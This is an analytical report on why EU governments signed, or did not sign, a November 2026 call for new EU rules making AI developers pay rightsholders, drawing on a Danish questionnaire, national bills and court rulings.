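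The questionnaire went through the Council's working party on copyright, so the replies probably came from the officials who handle copyright in each country, whichever ministry they work for. That makes the replies more relevant to a future vote than the statements of culture ministers. At least five of the twenty governments that replied had not backed the Portuguese initiative, since only fifteen had done so.

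### What the governments answered

Denmark asked governments whether they saw a need for more measures, beyond the AI Act's duties, to increase transparency and help the parties conclude licences. A "strong majority" did, while "a few" urged caution. MLex's *EU countries show support for ‘additional measures’ for AI copyright licensing* likewise reports that a "significant number" of states found the AI Act's transparency rules insufficient. Denmark asked separately whether the EU framework for licensing needed improvement. Over half of the states saw a need, "some" wanted more consultation and more time, and three saw no need.

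"Many" governments reported legal uncertainty about which acts relevant to copyright take place when a developer trains a model and when people use it. This matters for licensing because companies will not pay for permission they may not need. Some governments described the mining exception as "incomplete and inadequate" until someone resolves this uncertainty. One government preferred to wait for the courts, though the *Like Company* case may not settle the matter.

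To improve transparency, governments suggested a searchable register of training summaries at the AI Office, audits, and a duty for developers to log what their crawlers collect and show the logs to the authorities on request. The authorities could use such a log to check whether a crawler had ignored the novelist's opt-out. Timing may have affected these answers, because Denmark sent out its questions about five weeks before the AI Act's transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. Three governments saw problems with transparency but wanted to study the effects of the new duties before adding to them.

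On remuneration, Denmark gives no count. It writes that "Member States" find that rightsholders must receive proper payment, through licensing or by other means, which could describe three governments or all twenty. Hardly any government would object to the principle. They disagreed about how to put it into practice, as became clear when Denmark asked about particular measures:

| Possible EU measure | No position or not in favour | Recorded support |
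|---|---|---|
| Extended collective licences | 5, all without a position | "Most", if voluntary and limited to certain sectors |
| Mandatory collective management | 7 | No count |
| Arbitration of licensing disputes | 9 | 5 thought it could help |
| A duty to conclude licences | 13 | 3 saw benefits |
| An AI ombudsman | 10 | "Some" |
| A presumption that a developer used protected works | 6 | 7 |

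Under an extended collective licence, a collecting society can license the works of authors who never joined it, unless they withdraw. The novelist's book would be included in a deal with a developer by default, and she would receive a share. Under mandatory collective management, she could not withdraw and negotiate for herself. Governments were much more favourable to extended licences, and the condition that these be "voluntary" suggests that some had something weaker than the usual version in mind. Four states reported that their rightsholders disagreed about extended licences because authors have to opt out.

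Seven of the twenty governments favoured the presumption of use, which the European Parliament's committee later proposed. Six had no position or objected, and three wanted further discussion.

For every measure except the extended licence, the middle column combines governments that opposed the idea with those that had no official position. The thirteen counted against a duty to conclude licences may therefore include only a few real opponents, along with ministries that had not yet considered it. Several governments did object on principle, because such a duty would restrict freedom of contract.

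The idea of a statutory right to remuneration appeared in Denmark's last category, "other means", as one of several suggestions, with no count of the replies that made it. A year and a half after the questionnaire went out, thirteen governments asked the Commission to consider such a right. According to one reply, some interested parties wanted people who use AI output as a substitute for protected works to pay compensation, which a collecting society would manage. The German government's later plan also charges for AI output, but companies would pay.

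### How far to trust the answers

The summary's main weakness is that it doesn't name the governments, so nobody can match "three Member States" with those that later signed or did not sign. A few details suggest which country replied. One reply describes a regional court's ruling on a stock photograph in a training dataset and two lawsuits by a collecting society, which fits Germany. But such details come mostly from the questions on litigation and national law. Denmark summarised the policy preferences separately, so even if we know that Germany answered, we cannot tell which measures it wanted.

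The reluctant states are also hard to count. Under several of the measures, very similar wording appears for the position that the EU should concentrate on applying existing law and leave licensing to individual negotiation and voluntary collective management. Denmark attributes this position sometimes to one state and once to three. Elsewhere, Denmark mixes the governments' own opinions with those they passed on from rightsholders and companies, so a collecting society's demand can look like a ministry's policy.

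The questions also leaned toward licensing. Denmark, which had supported the Portuguese initiative, asked which measures would make licensing easier and improve payment. It did not ask whether the EU should keep the mining exception as it is or widen it for AI developers, though a government that wanted either could still say so in its reply. Seven states did not answer the AI licensing questions, and there is no way to know whether they were opposed, indifferent or short of staff.

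Even with these faults, the replies help explain the return to fifteen in November 2026. Governments that had asked for time to see how the AI Act worked had by then had more than a year, and could sign without contradicting themselves. The replies may also explain why the November demands, as reported, include payment but no mechanism for it. A majority of governments had wanted the EU to act, but most of the mechanisms Denmark listed lacked majority support. When thirteen states named a mechanism in December, they seem to have asked the Commission only to consider it.

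## Why the signatory governments signed

The one public reason the fifteen governments gave for backing the November note is that AI companies use creative work and should pay for it. German and Spanish ministers have explained their thinking in some detail. France's reasons mostly have to be inferred from domestic events, and Poland and the Netherlands have no statement of reasons on record.

Hardly any EU government would publicly reject the principle of payment, so it doesn't by itself explain much about why these governments signed. It is harder to explain why they wanted a new EU law, and why France, Poland and the Netherlands, which did not sign the May paper on copyright, supported a much stronger text in November.

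### Germany

Wolfram Weimer's stated argument is about fairness. In remarks that Schlinger quotes, he says that creative diversity comes from people's work and talent, and that he wants to make sure those who produce content do not end up with nothing. His office adds that AI draws very substantially on their work. This argument supports paying them, but it fits either a licence fee before training or a levy afterwards.

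Germany's other concern is the press. According to Hesse, Germany warned at the November meeting against EU digital rules that would disproportionately restrict the funding of journalism. Weimer edited newspapers and magazines and ran a publishing company before he joined the government. In September 2025, German publishers' associations took part in a complaint to the Federal Network Agency about Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results, which they say take readers away from them.

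The German government makes almost the same complaint in its position paper of 27 November. According to Mills, the government asks the Commission to identify gaps in copyright law that leave media companies exposed to this loss of readers. There is no public evidence that publishers shaped this text, but the resemblance is close enough that their lobbying probably had some effect.

GEMA, the music collecting society, lobbies for authors. In September 2024, it published a licence model under which AI providers would pay 30% of their net income from generative music products, plus a share of what the generated music earns later. The federal government's plan also resembles this model, since both link payment to what AI systems produce. Neither requires calculating what a single song contributed to an AI model.

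GEMA also went to court, suing OpenAI in November 2024 over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics largely intact in response to simple prompts, such as a request for the words of a song. OpenAI argued that its models store no texts, only patterns learned from the training data as a whole, and that the user who types a prompt is responsible for the answer. It also relied on the text and data mining exception.

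On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled mainly for GEMA. The judges reasoned that a model that returns a text on request must contain that text, even if only as numerical weights, and that this counts as a copy under copyright law. They accepted that the mining exception can cover copies made for analysis, such as those made when assembling a dataset. But they found that lyrics fixed in the finished model no longer serve any analysis, so the exception does not apply to them. They held OpenAI responsible for the output because it had chosen the training data and designed the model. GEMA lost only a side claim that garbled versions of the lyrics violated the songwriters' personality rights. The judgment was open to appeal, and the outcome of any appeal is unconfirmed.

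The Munich ruling would probably not help the novelist from the earlier example. A model may memorise famous lyrics because it is trained on copies from thousands of websites, but her novel appears on only one. If the model cannot reproduce the novel, the court's reasoning gives her no claim.

Courts in Hamburg have been more favourable to AI developers over the copying of works to compile training data. A photographer, Robert Kneschke, sued LAION, a non-profit that had copied one of his pictures while compiling a public dataset for training image generators. The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim in September 2024, and the appeal court upheld that result in December 2025. The Hamburg and Munich rulings do not strictly conflict, since they concern different copies. Under the two rulings, German authors have a good claim if a model can reproduce their work and usually none if it can't.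 This helps explain why GEMA wants legislation even after winning in court.

The federal justice ministry, which is responsible for copyright, shares Weimer's aim but takes a narrower approach. Weimer holds that anyone who uses creative work must pay, whereas the ministry's position paper proposes charging only for AI output that competes with human work.

The paper is nevertheless the best evidence that Germany means what it signed. dpa-AFX's *Bundesregierung will KI-Anbieter zur Kasse bitten* (2026) attributes the payment model to the federal government as a whole. German ministries normally have to agree on a position before the government sends it to Brussels, so the economy and digital ministries presumably accepted this one. No other signatory has a comparable paper on record.

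### France

Szczepanski reported that France played almost no part when Spain and Germany called for an ambitious revision of EU copyright law on 12 May 2026, and that its culture minister, Catherine Pégard, was absent. France signed the November call six months later, but neither Pégard nor anyone else in the French government is on record explaining the change.

The change may be smaller than it looks. The French culture minister was absent from the May debate in Brussels, but the Cannes film festival opened the same day and she had an obvious reason to be there. Her absence is therefore weak evidence of her views on copyright. The festival does not explain why France did not sign the written paper, however, since officials could have added its name days earlier.

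A better explanation for the hesitation is that the French government wants both to protect authors' rights and to build a French AI industry, and these aims are hard to combine. France has traditionally been one of the strongest defenders of authors' rights in the EU. It is also home to Mistral, a Paris-based developer of language models and the best-known hope for a French AI industry. In November 2023, during negotiations on the EU's AI Act, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for the most general models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Strict copyright rules would raise similar worries, because a developer with less money than its American competitors may struggle to pay for large amounts of text.

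The French government first tried to get rightsholders and AI developers to agree among themselves. From June 2025, the ministries for culture and digital affairs hosted talks, but these produced no general agreement on payment. In December 2025, a cross-party group of senators led by Laure Darcos introduced a bill that would make it easier for rightsholders to sue AI developers.

The bill addresses the problem of proof. Under its original text, a court would presume that an AI provider had used a protected work if some indication from the system's development, deployment or output made this plausible. The provider could then rebut the presumption with evidence. For example, if a chatbot could describe minor scenes from a novel that no review mentions, the novelist could point to that, and the provider would have to show that her book was not in its data. The European Parliament's committee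 proposed a narrower presumption that would apply only when a provider had failed to meet its transparency duties.

The senators hoped that companies facing such lawsuits would prefer to buy licences. The bill creates no right to payment, and a developer that proved it had stayed within the mining exception would still owe nothing. Neither the stage the bill had reached by November 2026 nor the French government's final position on it is confirmed.

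A national presumption might also expose Mistral to lawsuits before its American competitors, because French rightsholders can sue a company in Paris more easily than one in California. An EU law that applied to every model on the European market would spread the burden more evenly. This gives even officials who mainly care about French AI companies a reason to prefer EU legislation to the senators' bill, though none has publicly given it as France's reason for signing.

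Lobbying is the cause with the most direct evidence. French rightsholders were still pressing the government the day before the November meeting, which suggests that the pressure helped, though the government may already have been about to sign. The request was vague, which must have made signing easier, since France did not have to choose between a right to refuse and a right to payment. By then France would also have stood out if it had not joined a call for authors' rights that Germany and Spain supported.

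### Spain

Spain's reasons are the most focused on law. Its culture minister, Ernest Urtasun, raised three legal issues in May 2026. The two available accounts disagree about what one of them was, which Agence Europe reports as the conditions for training generative models on protected works.

GESAC describes the issue as which exploitation rights generative AI services use. Exploitation rights are the separate powers that make up copyright, such as the right to copy a work and the right to communicate it to the public. Article 4 is an exception to the right to copy and does not permit anyone to communicate a work to the public. Even if the exception covers training, a company may need permission for its chatbot to show users long passages from a novel. Spain seems to have wanted the EU to specify which rights apply at each stage, from crawling to the chatbot's answer.

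GESAC says that Spain wanted to go beyond the AI Act on transparency. This would require new obligations for AI companies, whereas guidance or a court ruling could in principle clarify the scope of Article 4 and the rights involved.

Urtasun's interest in these questions is probably related to an earlier failure. In November 2024 his ministry published a draft royal decree on extended collective licences for training general-purpose AI models. The ministry presented this as a way to get creators paid, but many writers, illustrators, translators and voice actors saw it as permission for a practice they had never agreed to, and objected to being included by default. The ministry withdrew the draft in January 2025.

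The decree also had a commercial weakness. A developer that believes Article 4 already lets it train free of charge on works without an opt-out has little reason to buy a Spanish licence for them. It would have a reason if the law clearly required a licence, but Spain cannot narrow the EU exception by decree. By May 2025, four months after the decree was withdrawn, Spain was urging a revision of the 2019 directive. The order of events suggests, but does not prove, that the failed decree led to this. Spain first tried to arrange payment without settling which uses need permission, then asked the EU to settle that question.

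Urtasun belongs to Sumar, the left-wing junior partner in the Spanish coalition, while the Socialists run the digital ministry. The government also funds ALIA, a family of public language models trained in Spanish and the country's other official languages, so Spain has some interest of its own in access to texts. Nothing on record suggests that this interest has softened Urtasun's demands.

### Poland and the Netherlands

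Poland was the first of the six known signatories to try to keep generative AI out of the mining exception. It was late in writing the 2019 directive into national law, and in February 2024 its culture ministry published a draft that excluded the creation of generative models from the exception for commercial mining. The ministry reasoned that EU legislators could not have had such models in mind in 2019. Technology companies and some lawyers objected that a member state could not narrow an EU exception on its own, and the version that became law that summer did not include the exclusion.

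The ministry had wanted this restriction in 2024 but learned that it could not get it at the national level, which gave it a clear reason to support EU legislation in 2026. It probably still wanted the restriction then, although the minister had changed.

The Polish press gave the government another reason to sign. In July 2024, newsrooms across the country protested that the same law left them too weak against large technology companies, and parliament then strengthened their position in negotiations over payment. Poland also had some experience with the subject. In their May 2026 paper for the Council of the European Union, the eight governments refer to "preliminary discussions" on AI and copyright under the Polish presidency in the first half of 2025.

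Poland's interests are mixed. Its digital ministry has funded PLLuM, a set of Polish-language models. The developers released some of these models only for non-commercial use because of rights in the training texts. Officials who work on PLLuM might prefer a guaranteed right to use texts in return for payment over a system in which any publisher can refuse.

The Dutch signature is harder to explain. The Netherlands backed neither of the earlier calls and, like Poland, had voted against the 2019 directive. No Dutch statement on the note is on record.

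A Dutch court ruling suggests one possible motive. In October 2024, the Amsterdam District Court ruled against the newspaper publisher DPG Media in a dispute with HowardsHome, a company that collects news for business clients. DPG had used robots.txt to block several named AI crawlers. The court found that this was not a valid opt-out from text and data mining by HowardsHome, whose crawler was not among those named. By that reasoning, a publisher would have to block all text and data mining or know every crawler in advance. A government that took the opt-out seriously could conclude that the opt-out needed fixing.

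Dutch public research organisations are using state funding to build GPT-NL, a Dutch language model. In 2025 the country's news publishers agreed to supply it with their archives in return for a share of the revenue. This shows that a developer can train a model on licensed journalism, at least when the state provides much of the funding. Dutch ministers could reasonably ask why larger companies should get the same material for free, though it is unconfirmed whether any of them did.

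Poland and the Netherlands had also worked with Germany on media policy. All six known signatories of the November note were among the eleven governments behind the May paper on media regulation, which aimed to strengthen independent and pluralistic media (Council of the European Union, 2026). When Germany looked for supporters in November, it could start with governments that already shared its worries about the media's finances and the power of online platforms.

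The other five signatories of the media paper are Croatia, Estonia, Finland, Italy and Latvia. Greece, Portugal, Slovakia and Slovenia signed only the copyright paper that month. Together, the two papers had fifteen different signatories. The November call also had fifteen, but the matching number could easily be a coincidence, so they may not be the same states.

### The smaller states

Austria is the only smaller state confirmed as a signatory. The others in the table are plausible candidates. The reasons come from the May debate, as reported by Agence Europe, or from the joint paper.

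| State | November signature | Reason on record |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Confirmed | Joint paper only |
| Portugal | Unconfirmed | Transparent AI models and fair payment |
| Greece | Unconfirmed | AI must serve people |
| Latvia | Unconfirmed | Current rules do not deal with generative models |
| Croatia | Unconfirmed | The creative sector's concerns require a quick revision |
| Estonia, Slovakia, Slovenia | Unconfirmed | Joint paper only |

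These one-line summaries of ministers' speeches are not equally informative. Latvia's point is about a gap in the law, which is a natural reason to legislate. The Greek remark is compatible with almost any position on AI.

The joint paper gives fuller arguments, which the eight governments took from the European Parliament's March resolution. One economic argument is that culture employs around 8 million people in the EU. The resolution also puts the sector at about 4% of EU value added and 6.9% of EU GDP. Value added and GDP measure nearly the same thing, so the two percentages must use different definitions of the sector, and neither is strong evidence of its economic importance.

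Parliament also accuses AI providers of collecting works without permission, ignoring opt-outs, using pirated copies and failing to seek licences. It wants a licensing market that restores rightsholders' bargaining power. It warns that AI-generated content could displace human creation and blur the line between truth and falsehood enough to endanger democracy.

Bargaining power is probably the argument that matters most to small states. An AI developer loses almost nothing by leaving out a novel written in Slovene, so refusing permission gives the novelist little leverage, and her publisher is too small to negotiate with a company in California. A collecting society that licensed all Slovene literature would have somewhat more leverage, and a right to payment under EU law would not depend on the developer wanting Slovene books. Austria's government more likely had the German market in mind.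 Austrian authors often publish with German houses, so any system that Germany obtains will affect them directly.

### Creative industries

A government with a large creative sector has more authors to protect and faces better-organised lobbies. This fits Germany, where GEMA and the publishers are powerful, and Spain, whose publishing and music industries also sell to Latin America. It may also explain why the culture ministers of large states were willing to put political effort into the subject.

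The size of a country's cultural sector alone does not explain which governments took the lead. France's cultural industries are among the largest in Europe and have excellent access to ministers, yet eight other governments signed the May paper without France. Slovakia co-wrote the paper even though culture accounts for a relatively small share of its employment.

The size of the sector seems to affect how much pressure a government faces. The government's response also depends on who opposes that pressure, which in France includes a national AI company with the president's support.

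### Small languages and the media

Publishers in Estonia, Latvia, Slovakia and Slovenia serve small language communities and cannot spread their costs over many readers. If AI-generated books or news took even a modest share of sales, some kinds of local writing might stop being viable. The theory therefore accounts well for much of the support in May 2026.

The small-language explanation fits Spain badly. Spain's government was the most active in May, and Spanish has roughly half a billion native speakers. Spain does have smaller languages, such as Basque and Galician, but Urtasun's reported arguments concerned the scope of an exception and didn't involve those languages. German and French are not small languages either.

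Small states also have a reason to hesitate. An AI model needs a lot of Estonian text to write good Estonian, and if licences are expensive, a developer may train on less of it. Estonians would then get worse AI tools, or use them in English. A right to payment that still let developers use the text would avoid this, while a stronger right to refuse could make it worse. Governments of countries with small languages may therefore prefer the German payment model to a system based on individual permission.

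Concern about the media explains the signatures better than language does. It fits Germany's position paper, Poland's dispute with its newspapers and the Dutch case against HowardsHome. All six known signatories had also joined the media paper in May. The chance that six states drawn at random from the twenty-seven would all be among the eleven on that paper is about 1 in 640, but the six are not a random sample. Journalists tend to name large states, and large states sign many papers. Portugal does not fit the media explanation well, because it led the 2025 copyright call but did not join the media paper.

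### One rule for the EU

Governments may also have signed because they wanted one rule in place of many. The replies to the Danish questionnaire provide some evidence for this. In the final version of its paper on the replies, which the Council of the European Union circulated on 8 December 2025, Denmark finds that governments face many of the same problems, caused by fast-moving technology, large global companies and an internet without borders. A majority of those that replied wanted "immediate further action" on transparency and licensing. Denmark wrote in its draft that "many" governments reported legal uncertainty, but changed this to "some" in the final version.

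Denmark lists seven possible changes, including legislation on training, distribution and output; licence terms that all member states would recognise; a presumption of use; and a duty on AI companies to block prompts that may lead to infringing output. The list does not include a duty to conclude licences or an AI ombudsman, both of which had won little support. It also leaves out a statutory right to remuneration, which, according to Teraz.sk, thirteen governments asked the Commission to consider a year later.

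An EU rule could leave some matters to member states. The Council of the European Union records in the questionnaire summary that countries have their own traditions of collective management, mediation and contracts. Governments may want the same rule on whether developers need permission, while keeping their own collecting societies and procedures for the rest. Mandatory collective management would leave less room for these national differences, which may be one reason few governments were enthusiastic about it.

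Some signatories prefer EU law simply because national law cannot achieve what they want. Poland found that it could not exclude generative AI from the mining exception on its own. Spain could offer a licence but could not require developers to get one. A government that wants a general right to payment therefore needs EU legislation, whether or not it cares about uniformity.

France is again an exception, because its senators first proposed a national bill. They could do so because the bill's presumption of use would change the rules of evidence and leave the mining exception in place. If the bill became law, novelists would have an easier time in a Paris court than in a Dutch or German one, which is the kind of difference that supporters of a single rule want to avoid. The French government might still use the bill as a model for an EU-wide presumption.

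The wish for a single EU rule explains why the governments turned to the Commission, but not why they demanded payment. An AI company that dislikes dealing with twenty-seven legal systems can make the same argument for a wider copyright exception.

### The case before the Court of Justice

The national rulings would matter less if the Court of Justice settled the law, but *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25) was still pending at the end of November 2026, according to Mills. Judgments usually follow an Advocate General's opinion by several months, so this one may come in the first half of 2027, when the Commission could also present a proposal.

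None of the signatories is on record citing the case as a reason for signing. The eight governments do not mention it in their May paper, nor does Weimer in his reported statements. It is unconfirmed whether the November note refers to it. Advocate General Szpunar's opinion came out only two weeks before the note became public, and Germany had probably begun collecting signatures by then. The opinion more likely helped persuade the last few governments to sign than prompted the initiative.

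Szpunar's advice could have helped persuade governments to sign. Under it, authors would get no payment for AI training, so ministers who had hoped the judges would force AI companies to pay had little reason to keep waiting.

The German proposal seems unlikely to assume a ruling in favour of rightsholders, although Mills thinks it does. If the Court held that training generally requires permission, authors could demand licence fees under existing law, and a separate payment for competing output would be less urgent. The German model is most useful if training turns out to be lawful, because authors would then have no other claim. Hubig presented her plans on 9 November, six days after the opinion. She had surely started work on them before the opinion, but it made them look more necessary.

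## The states that did not sign

Twelve of the EU's twenty-seven member states did not sign the November note. Their names have not been confirmed, nor have those of nine of the fifteen signatories, but the earlier joint calls narrow the possibilities.

Of the states not confirmed as signatories, Portugal, Greece, Slovakia, Croatia, Slovenia, Latvia and Estonia are the most likely to have signed. If all seven did, then two of the remaining fourteen also signed and twelve did not. The table lists those fourteen by population in 2025.

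| State | Population (millions) | Ministry usually in charge of copyright | Last recorded support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 58.9 | Culture | Co-author, May 2025 |
| Romania | 19.0 | Culture | None |
| Belgium | 11.9 | Economy | None |
| Czechia | 10.9 | Culture | None |
| Sweden | 10.6 | Justice | None |
| Hungary | 9.5 | Justice | Joined the revised paper, May 2025 |
| Bulgaria | 6.4 | Culture | None |
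| Denmark | 6.0 | Culture | Spoke, May 2025 |
| Finland | 5.6 | Education and culture | Spoke, May 2025 |
| Ireland | 5.4 | Enterprise | None |
| Lithuania | 2.9 | Culture | Spoke, May 2025 |
| Cyprus | 1.0 | Commerce | Spoke, May 2025 |
| Luxembourg | 0.7 | Economy | None |
| Malta | 0.6 | Economy | None |

France, Poland and Spain had signed by 20 November, so Italy and Romania are the only large states that may not have signed. Italy matters more because it has more people than the next four states in the table combined.

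There is perhaps a three in four chance that Italy did not sign. Hesse names France, Poland and Spain as supporters, and Schlinger adds Austria and the Netherlands. Anyone naming a few states to show a coalition's weight would normally include Italy, the EU's third most populous state. But Italy signed the May 2026 paper on media regulation, as did all six known signatories of the November note, so it may have signed the note too.

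### What a missing signature can mean

Sixteen states were outside the initiative on Tuesday 17 November, but four of them had joined by Friday. France was probably one of the four, and the names of the other three are unconfirmed. Since these states joined so soon afterwards, a missing name does not necessarily mean that a state refused.

| Possible reason | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
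| Opposition to a new law | A minister speaks against the request, or the government defends the present rules in writing |
| Waiting for the Commission | The government asks for the results of the copyright review before any proposal |
| Disagreement between ministries | The culture minister praises the note while another ministry warns against it |
| Neutrality of the presidency | The state takes a position soon after its term in the chair ends |
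| Preference for national law | The government has its own law or bill and asks the EU to leave room for it |
| Late decision | The state joins the next joint text, or speaks in support without signing |

These reasons can overlap. A culture minister who fails to persuade the economy ministry may tell colleagues in Brussels that the country is waiting for the review, a polite explanation that they would find hard to disprove.

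In late 2024, the Hungarian presidency of the Council of the European Union summarised member states' replies to an earlier questionnaire on AI and copyright. The summary mentions a high number of studies, surveys and research projects in the member states. Waiting was natural then because governments were still forming their views. Two years later that excuse is weaker, but a cautious ministry can still cite the Commission's own review, which is unfinished.

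The best evidence would be the governments' own submissions to the Commission, because a submission goes through more ministries than a culture minister's signature does and has to address the options. Germany sent its position paper on 27 November, more than three weeks after the targeted consultation closed, so others may still arrive.

### Italy

In May 2025, Italy was one of the first three governments to raise the matter. Creatives Unite's *Portugal, Spain and Italy to address artist copyright protection in AI* describes their note as recognising opportunities and challenges in general-purpose AI. A year later, Italy signed the media paper but not the copyright paper that eight other states submitted for the same session. Its officials were working with German and Spanish colleagues that week, so they very probably knew about the copyright paper.

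Between the two meetings, Italy passed Law 132 of September 2025, the first general AI law in any member state. The law amends the Italian copyright act. Under one amendment, copyright covers works that people make with the help of AI only if they result from the author's own intellectual work.

The other amendment concerns training. It lets anyone with lawful access to works online or in a database copy them and extract text and data from them using AI, expressly including generative AI, provided they comply with the Italian versions of Articles 3 and 4 of the 2019 copyright directive. In effect, the Italian parliament decided that the text and data mining exception applies to the training of generative models, subject to the opt-out. The Court of Justice could still overrule it, because Italy cannot interpret an EU directive for the other member states.

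This puts Italy at odds with some of the signatories. Poland tried in 2024 to write the opposite rule into national law, and Spain wants the EU to confirm that Article 4 covers only certain acts. If the Commission proposed to take generative AI out of the exception, Italy would have to repeal a clause barely a year old. Italy could more easily accept a right to payment alongside the exception, because developers would keep their access but have to pay for it.

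However, the law also makes it a criminal offence to extract text or data in breach of the exceptions, including by means of AI. A developer that ignored an Italian novelist's opt-out could face prosecution as well as a civil claim. The threat is modest in practice, because the copyright act sets a fine of about €50 to €2,000 and someone would still have to show that the developer had taken text from the book.

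A further clause required the government to write detailed rules on the use of data and algorithms in training within twelve months of the law's entry into force in October 2025. Wherever the AI Act applies, these rules could not add to its obligations. It is unconfirmed whether the government has adopted them. Germany's request for more transparency about training data may well require obligations that go beyond the Act. An Italian ministry that supported such obligations in Brussels would be asking the EU to impose what Italy's parliament had barred the government from adding in national rules.

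Italian ministers have paid some attention to authors. In 2023, Alberto Barachini, the undersecretary responsible for publishing, set up an expert commission on AI and journalism. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has also advised the Vatican on AI, became its chairman in early 2024. The record contains no Italian statement on the November note, including any minister's explanation for not signing it.

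If Italy did stay out, the best explanation is that it prefers its own law. Opposition would be surprising from a government that helped start the series of joint calls. Disagreement between ministries is possible, since Italy too has companies and universities that develop language models, and in 2023 it joined France and Germany in resisting binding rules for the most general models. But France and Germany signed despite the same history. Italy could also have decided late, and it may be among the thirteen states behind the call of 3 December.

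If Italy did not sign, its absence would be more informative than most, because its culture ministry is in charge of copyright. The officials who would have had to approve the signature would also advise on a future EU law, so the absence would be harder to dismiss as a formality.

### Ireland

Ireland held the presidency of the Council in the second half of 2026, and its presidency website lists the culture ministers' meeting of 20 November. An Irish minister therefore chaired the session at which Germany presented its request. The country in the chair usually does not sign other governments' joint papers, because it has to keep the meeting moving, sum up fairly and later negotiate with governments on every side.

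Not signing may reveal little about a state's position. Poland did not back the Portuguese initiative in May 2025, when it held the Council presidency, but by November 2026 it had signed a much more demanding text.

Ireland's neutrality applies only while it holds the chair, but it is also missing from the recorded supporters of May 2025 and May 2026, when it was free to speak. Its economic interests may explain why. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all run European operations from Dublin, and about ten multinational groups, most of them American, pay more than half of the country's corporation tax. The enterprise department handles copyright and also works to attract such companies. A culture minister who wanted to sign would need the agreement of colleagues with a strong interest in staying on good terms with these companies.

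That gives the Irish government a motive, but it does not establish the government's position. As far as the record shows, the government has not publicly rejected payment for authors, and it has writers, musicians and newspapers to consider too. Irish novelists write in English, the language AI developers want most, so they may have more to gain from licensing than authors who write in languages with fewer speakers.

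The first good chance to test why Ireland did not sign comes in January 2027, when Lithuania takes over the presidency and Ireland no longer has to stay neutral. If Ireland then joins a German-led text, neutrality was probably enough to explain its absence in November. If it still does not join, that would suggest the enterprise department was a reason. Lithuania supported the May 2025 call, but the presidency will give it a reason to stay neutral just as the Commission may be finishing its proposal.

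### Sweden, Denmark and the silent states

Sweden's record is the closest to opposition, although the evidence is indirect. In June 2025, Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson called the EU's AI rules confusing and wanted to pause them. A government that finds the existing rules too heavy is unlikely to rush to add more. But he was talking about the AI Act, which regulates AI systems, not about a right to payment for composers. Sweden also held a general election in September 2026, so its 2025 position may be out of date.

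Swedish ministers have another reason to wait. In September 2025, STIM, the Swedish music collecting society, launched a licence that lets AI companies train on its members' songs in return for payment. If such licences spread, a government could reasonably conclude that giving the market time would be better than passing a directive. But only companies that want permission will buy a licence, and developers who rely on the mining exception or train in the United States have little reason to seek it.

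Denmark backed the 2025 call, and its culture ministry is responsible for copyright. While it held the Council presidency, it found that most of the governments that answered its questionnaire wanted the EU to do more. If Denmark did not sign the 2026 call, opposition is the least likely reason.

In June 2025, the Danish government announced an amendment to the copyright act that would give everyone a right against realistic AI imitations of their face, body and voice. People could demand that a platform take down a deepfake without first proving damage to their reputation. Whether the amendment has become law is unconfirmed. The Commission has since listed action against imitations of performers among its possible measures, so the Danish plan may turn out to be a trial run for EU legislation. Denmark has also long used extended collective licences, and could consider them sufficient to get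 rights holders paid in its own market.

If two of the fourteen signed, Finland is a sensible guess for one of them. Finland and Italy are the only two of the fourteen that signed the May paper on media regulation, and Finland had also supported the Portuguese call.

Hungary joined the 2025 paper only in a later revision and was absent in both May and November 2026. It held a parliamentary election in April 2026, a month before the culture ministers' debate, so its absence in May may mean only that no minister was in a position to approve a new initiative. This explanation is weaker for November.

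Romania, the second-largest possible absentee, has no recorded part in either of the earlier calls and no recorded statement against them. The same is true of Belgium, Czechia, Bulgaria, Luxembourg and Malta. Their silence on both occasions suggests that the subject is not a priority for these governments, and uncommitted governments may be easier to win over than those with a law to defend.

### Culture ministries and economy ministries

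The clash that Bertuzzi expected in 2025 between culture and economy ministries comes from their different work. Culture ministries fund film, books and theatre, and hear mostly from authors, publishers and collecting societies. Economy and digital ministries try to attract data centres and start-ups, and hear from companies that want cheap access to data. Internazionale's *Come proteggere l’arte europea dall’intelligenza artificiale* (2026), which introduces a video by the broadcaster Arte, notes that companies are pressing both national parliaments and the EU institutions not to make the rules too strict.

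Germany is a well-documented case. In May 2025, a few weeks after taking office, Wolfram Weimer proposed a 10% levy on large online platforms such as Google and Meta, arguing that they earn a great deal from media and cultural content and give little back. Within days, Katherina Reiche, the economy minister, publicly objected that Germany should be talking about fewer trade barriers, not more. The levy had not become law by the end of that year.

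The German culture commissioner's support for a levy did not mean that the federal government would adopt one. The commissioner's position on AI and copyright is likewise not proof of the government's, although the government has since backed a payment model, dpa-AFX reported.

Several differences may explain why the platform levy stalled while the copyright model went to Brussels. The levy would have been a national charge on mostly American companies, and Reiche had to consider a possible trade dispute. The copyright model would apply across the EU and to European developers too. It also came from the justice ministry, which has no particular quarrel with the economy ministry. Finally, a proposal to the Commission has no immediate consequences. The economy ministry might object again if the Commission turned it into a draft directive with rates and deadlines.

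In a state that did not sign, the same disagreement may have ended earlier. Before a culture minister signs a joint paper, officials normally ask other ministries whether they object. If the economy ministry asks for a few more weeks, the meeting passes and the state's name is missing from the paper, although no one has decided against signing. Outsiders cannot tell this delay from a refusal by the whole cabinet.

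In Belgium, Ireland and Luxembourg, an economic ministry is in charge of copyright. The decision to sign a culture ministers' paper would therefore have to start in a ministry that does not control the subject. This arrangement may explain the three states' absence from earlier calls as much as any opinion of AI does. Their eventual position would come from officials who have not yet had to declare one.

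### The case against a new law

Companies and researchers have argued against new legislation in more detail than any government has. No member state is on record as using their arguments to explain why it did not sign. In the replies to the Danish questionnaire, however, at least one unnamed government preferred to apply existing law and leave licensing to negotiation, which is close to the industry's position.

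Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, objects to reopening the EU's current rules on AI and copyright in its *Update on AI & Copyright* (2026). It considers the rules a fair balance because developers may use publicly accessible content and rightsholders may reserve their rights. Bitkom expects that reopening them would cause years of legal uncertainty that would hurt European developers, including small companies and start-ups, without giving creators much additional protection.

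This worry is serious because legislation would take years. If the Commission proposed a directive in 2027 and it took as long as the last one, national laws would be in place around 2032. A start-up that compiled a dataset in 2028 would not know whether it would later owe money for it. Google could set aside a reserve and carry on, while a company with twenty employees might have trouble finding investors.

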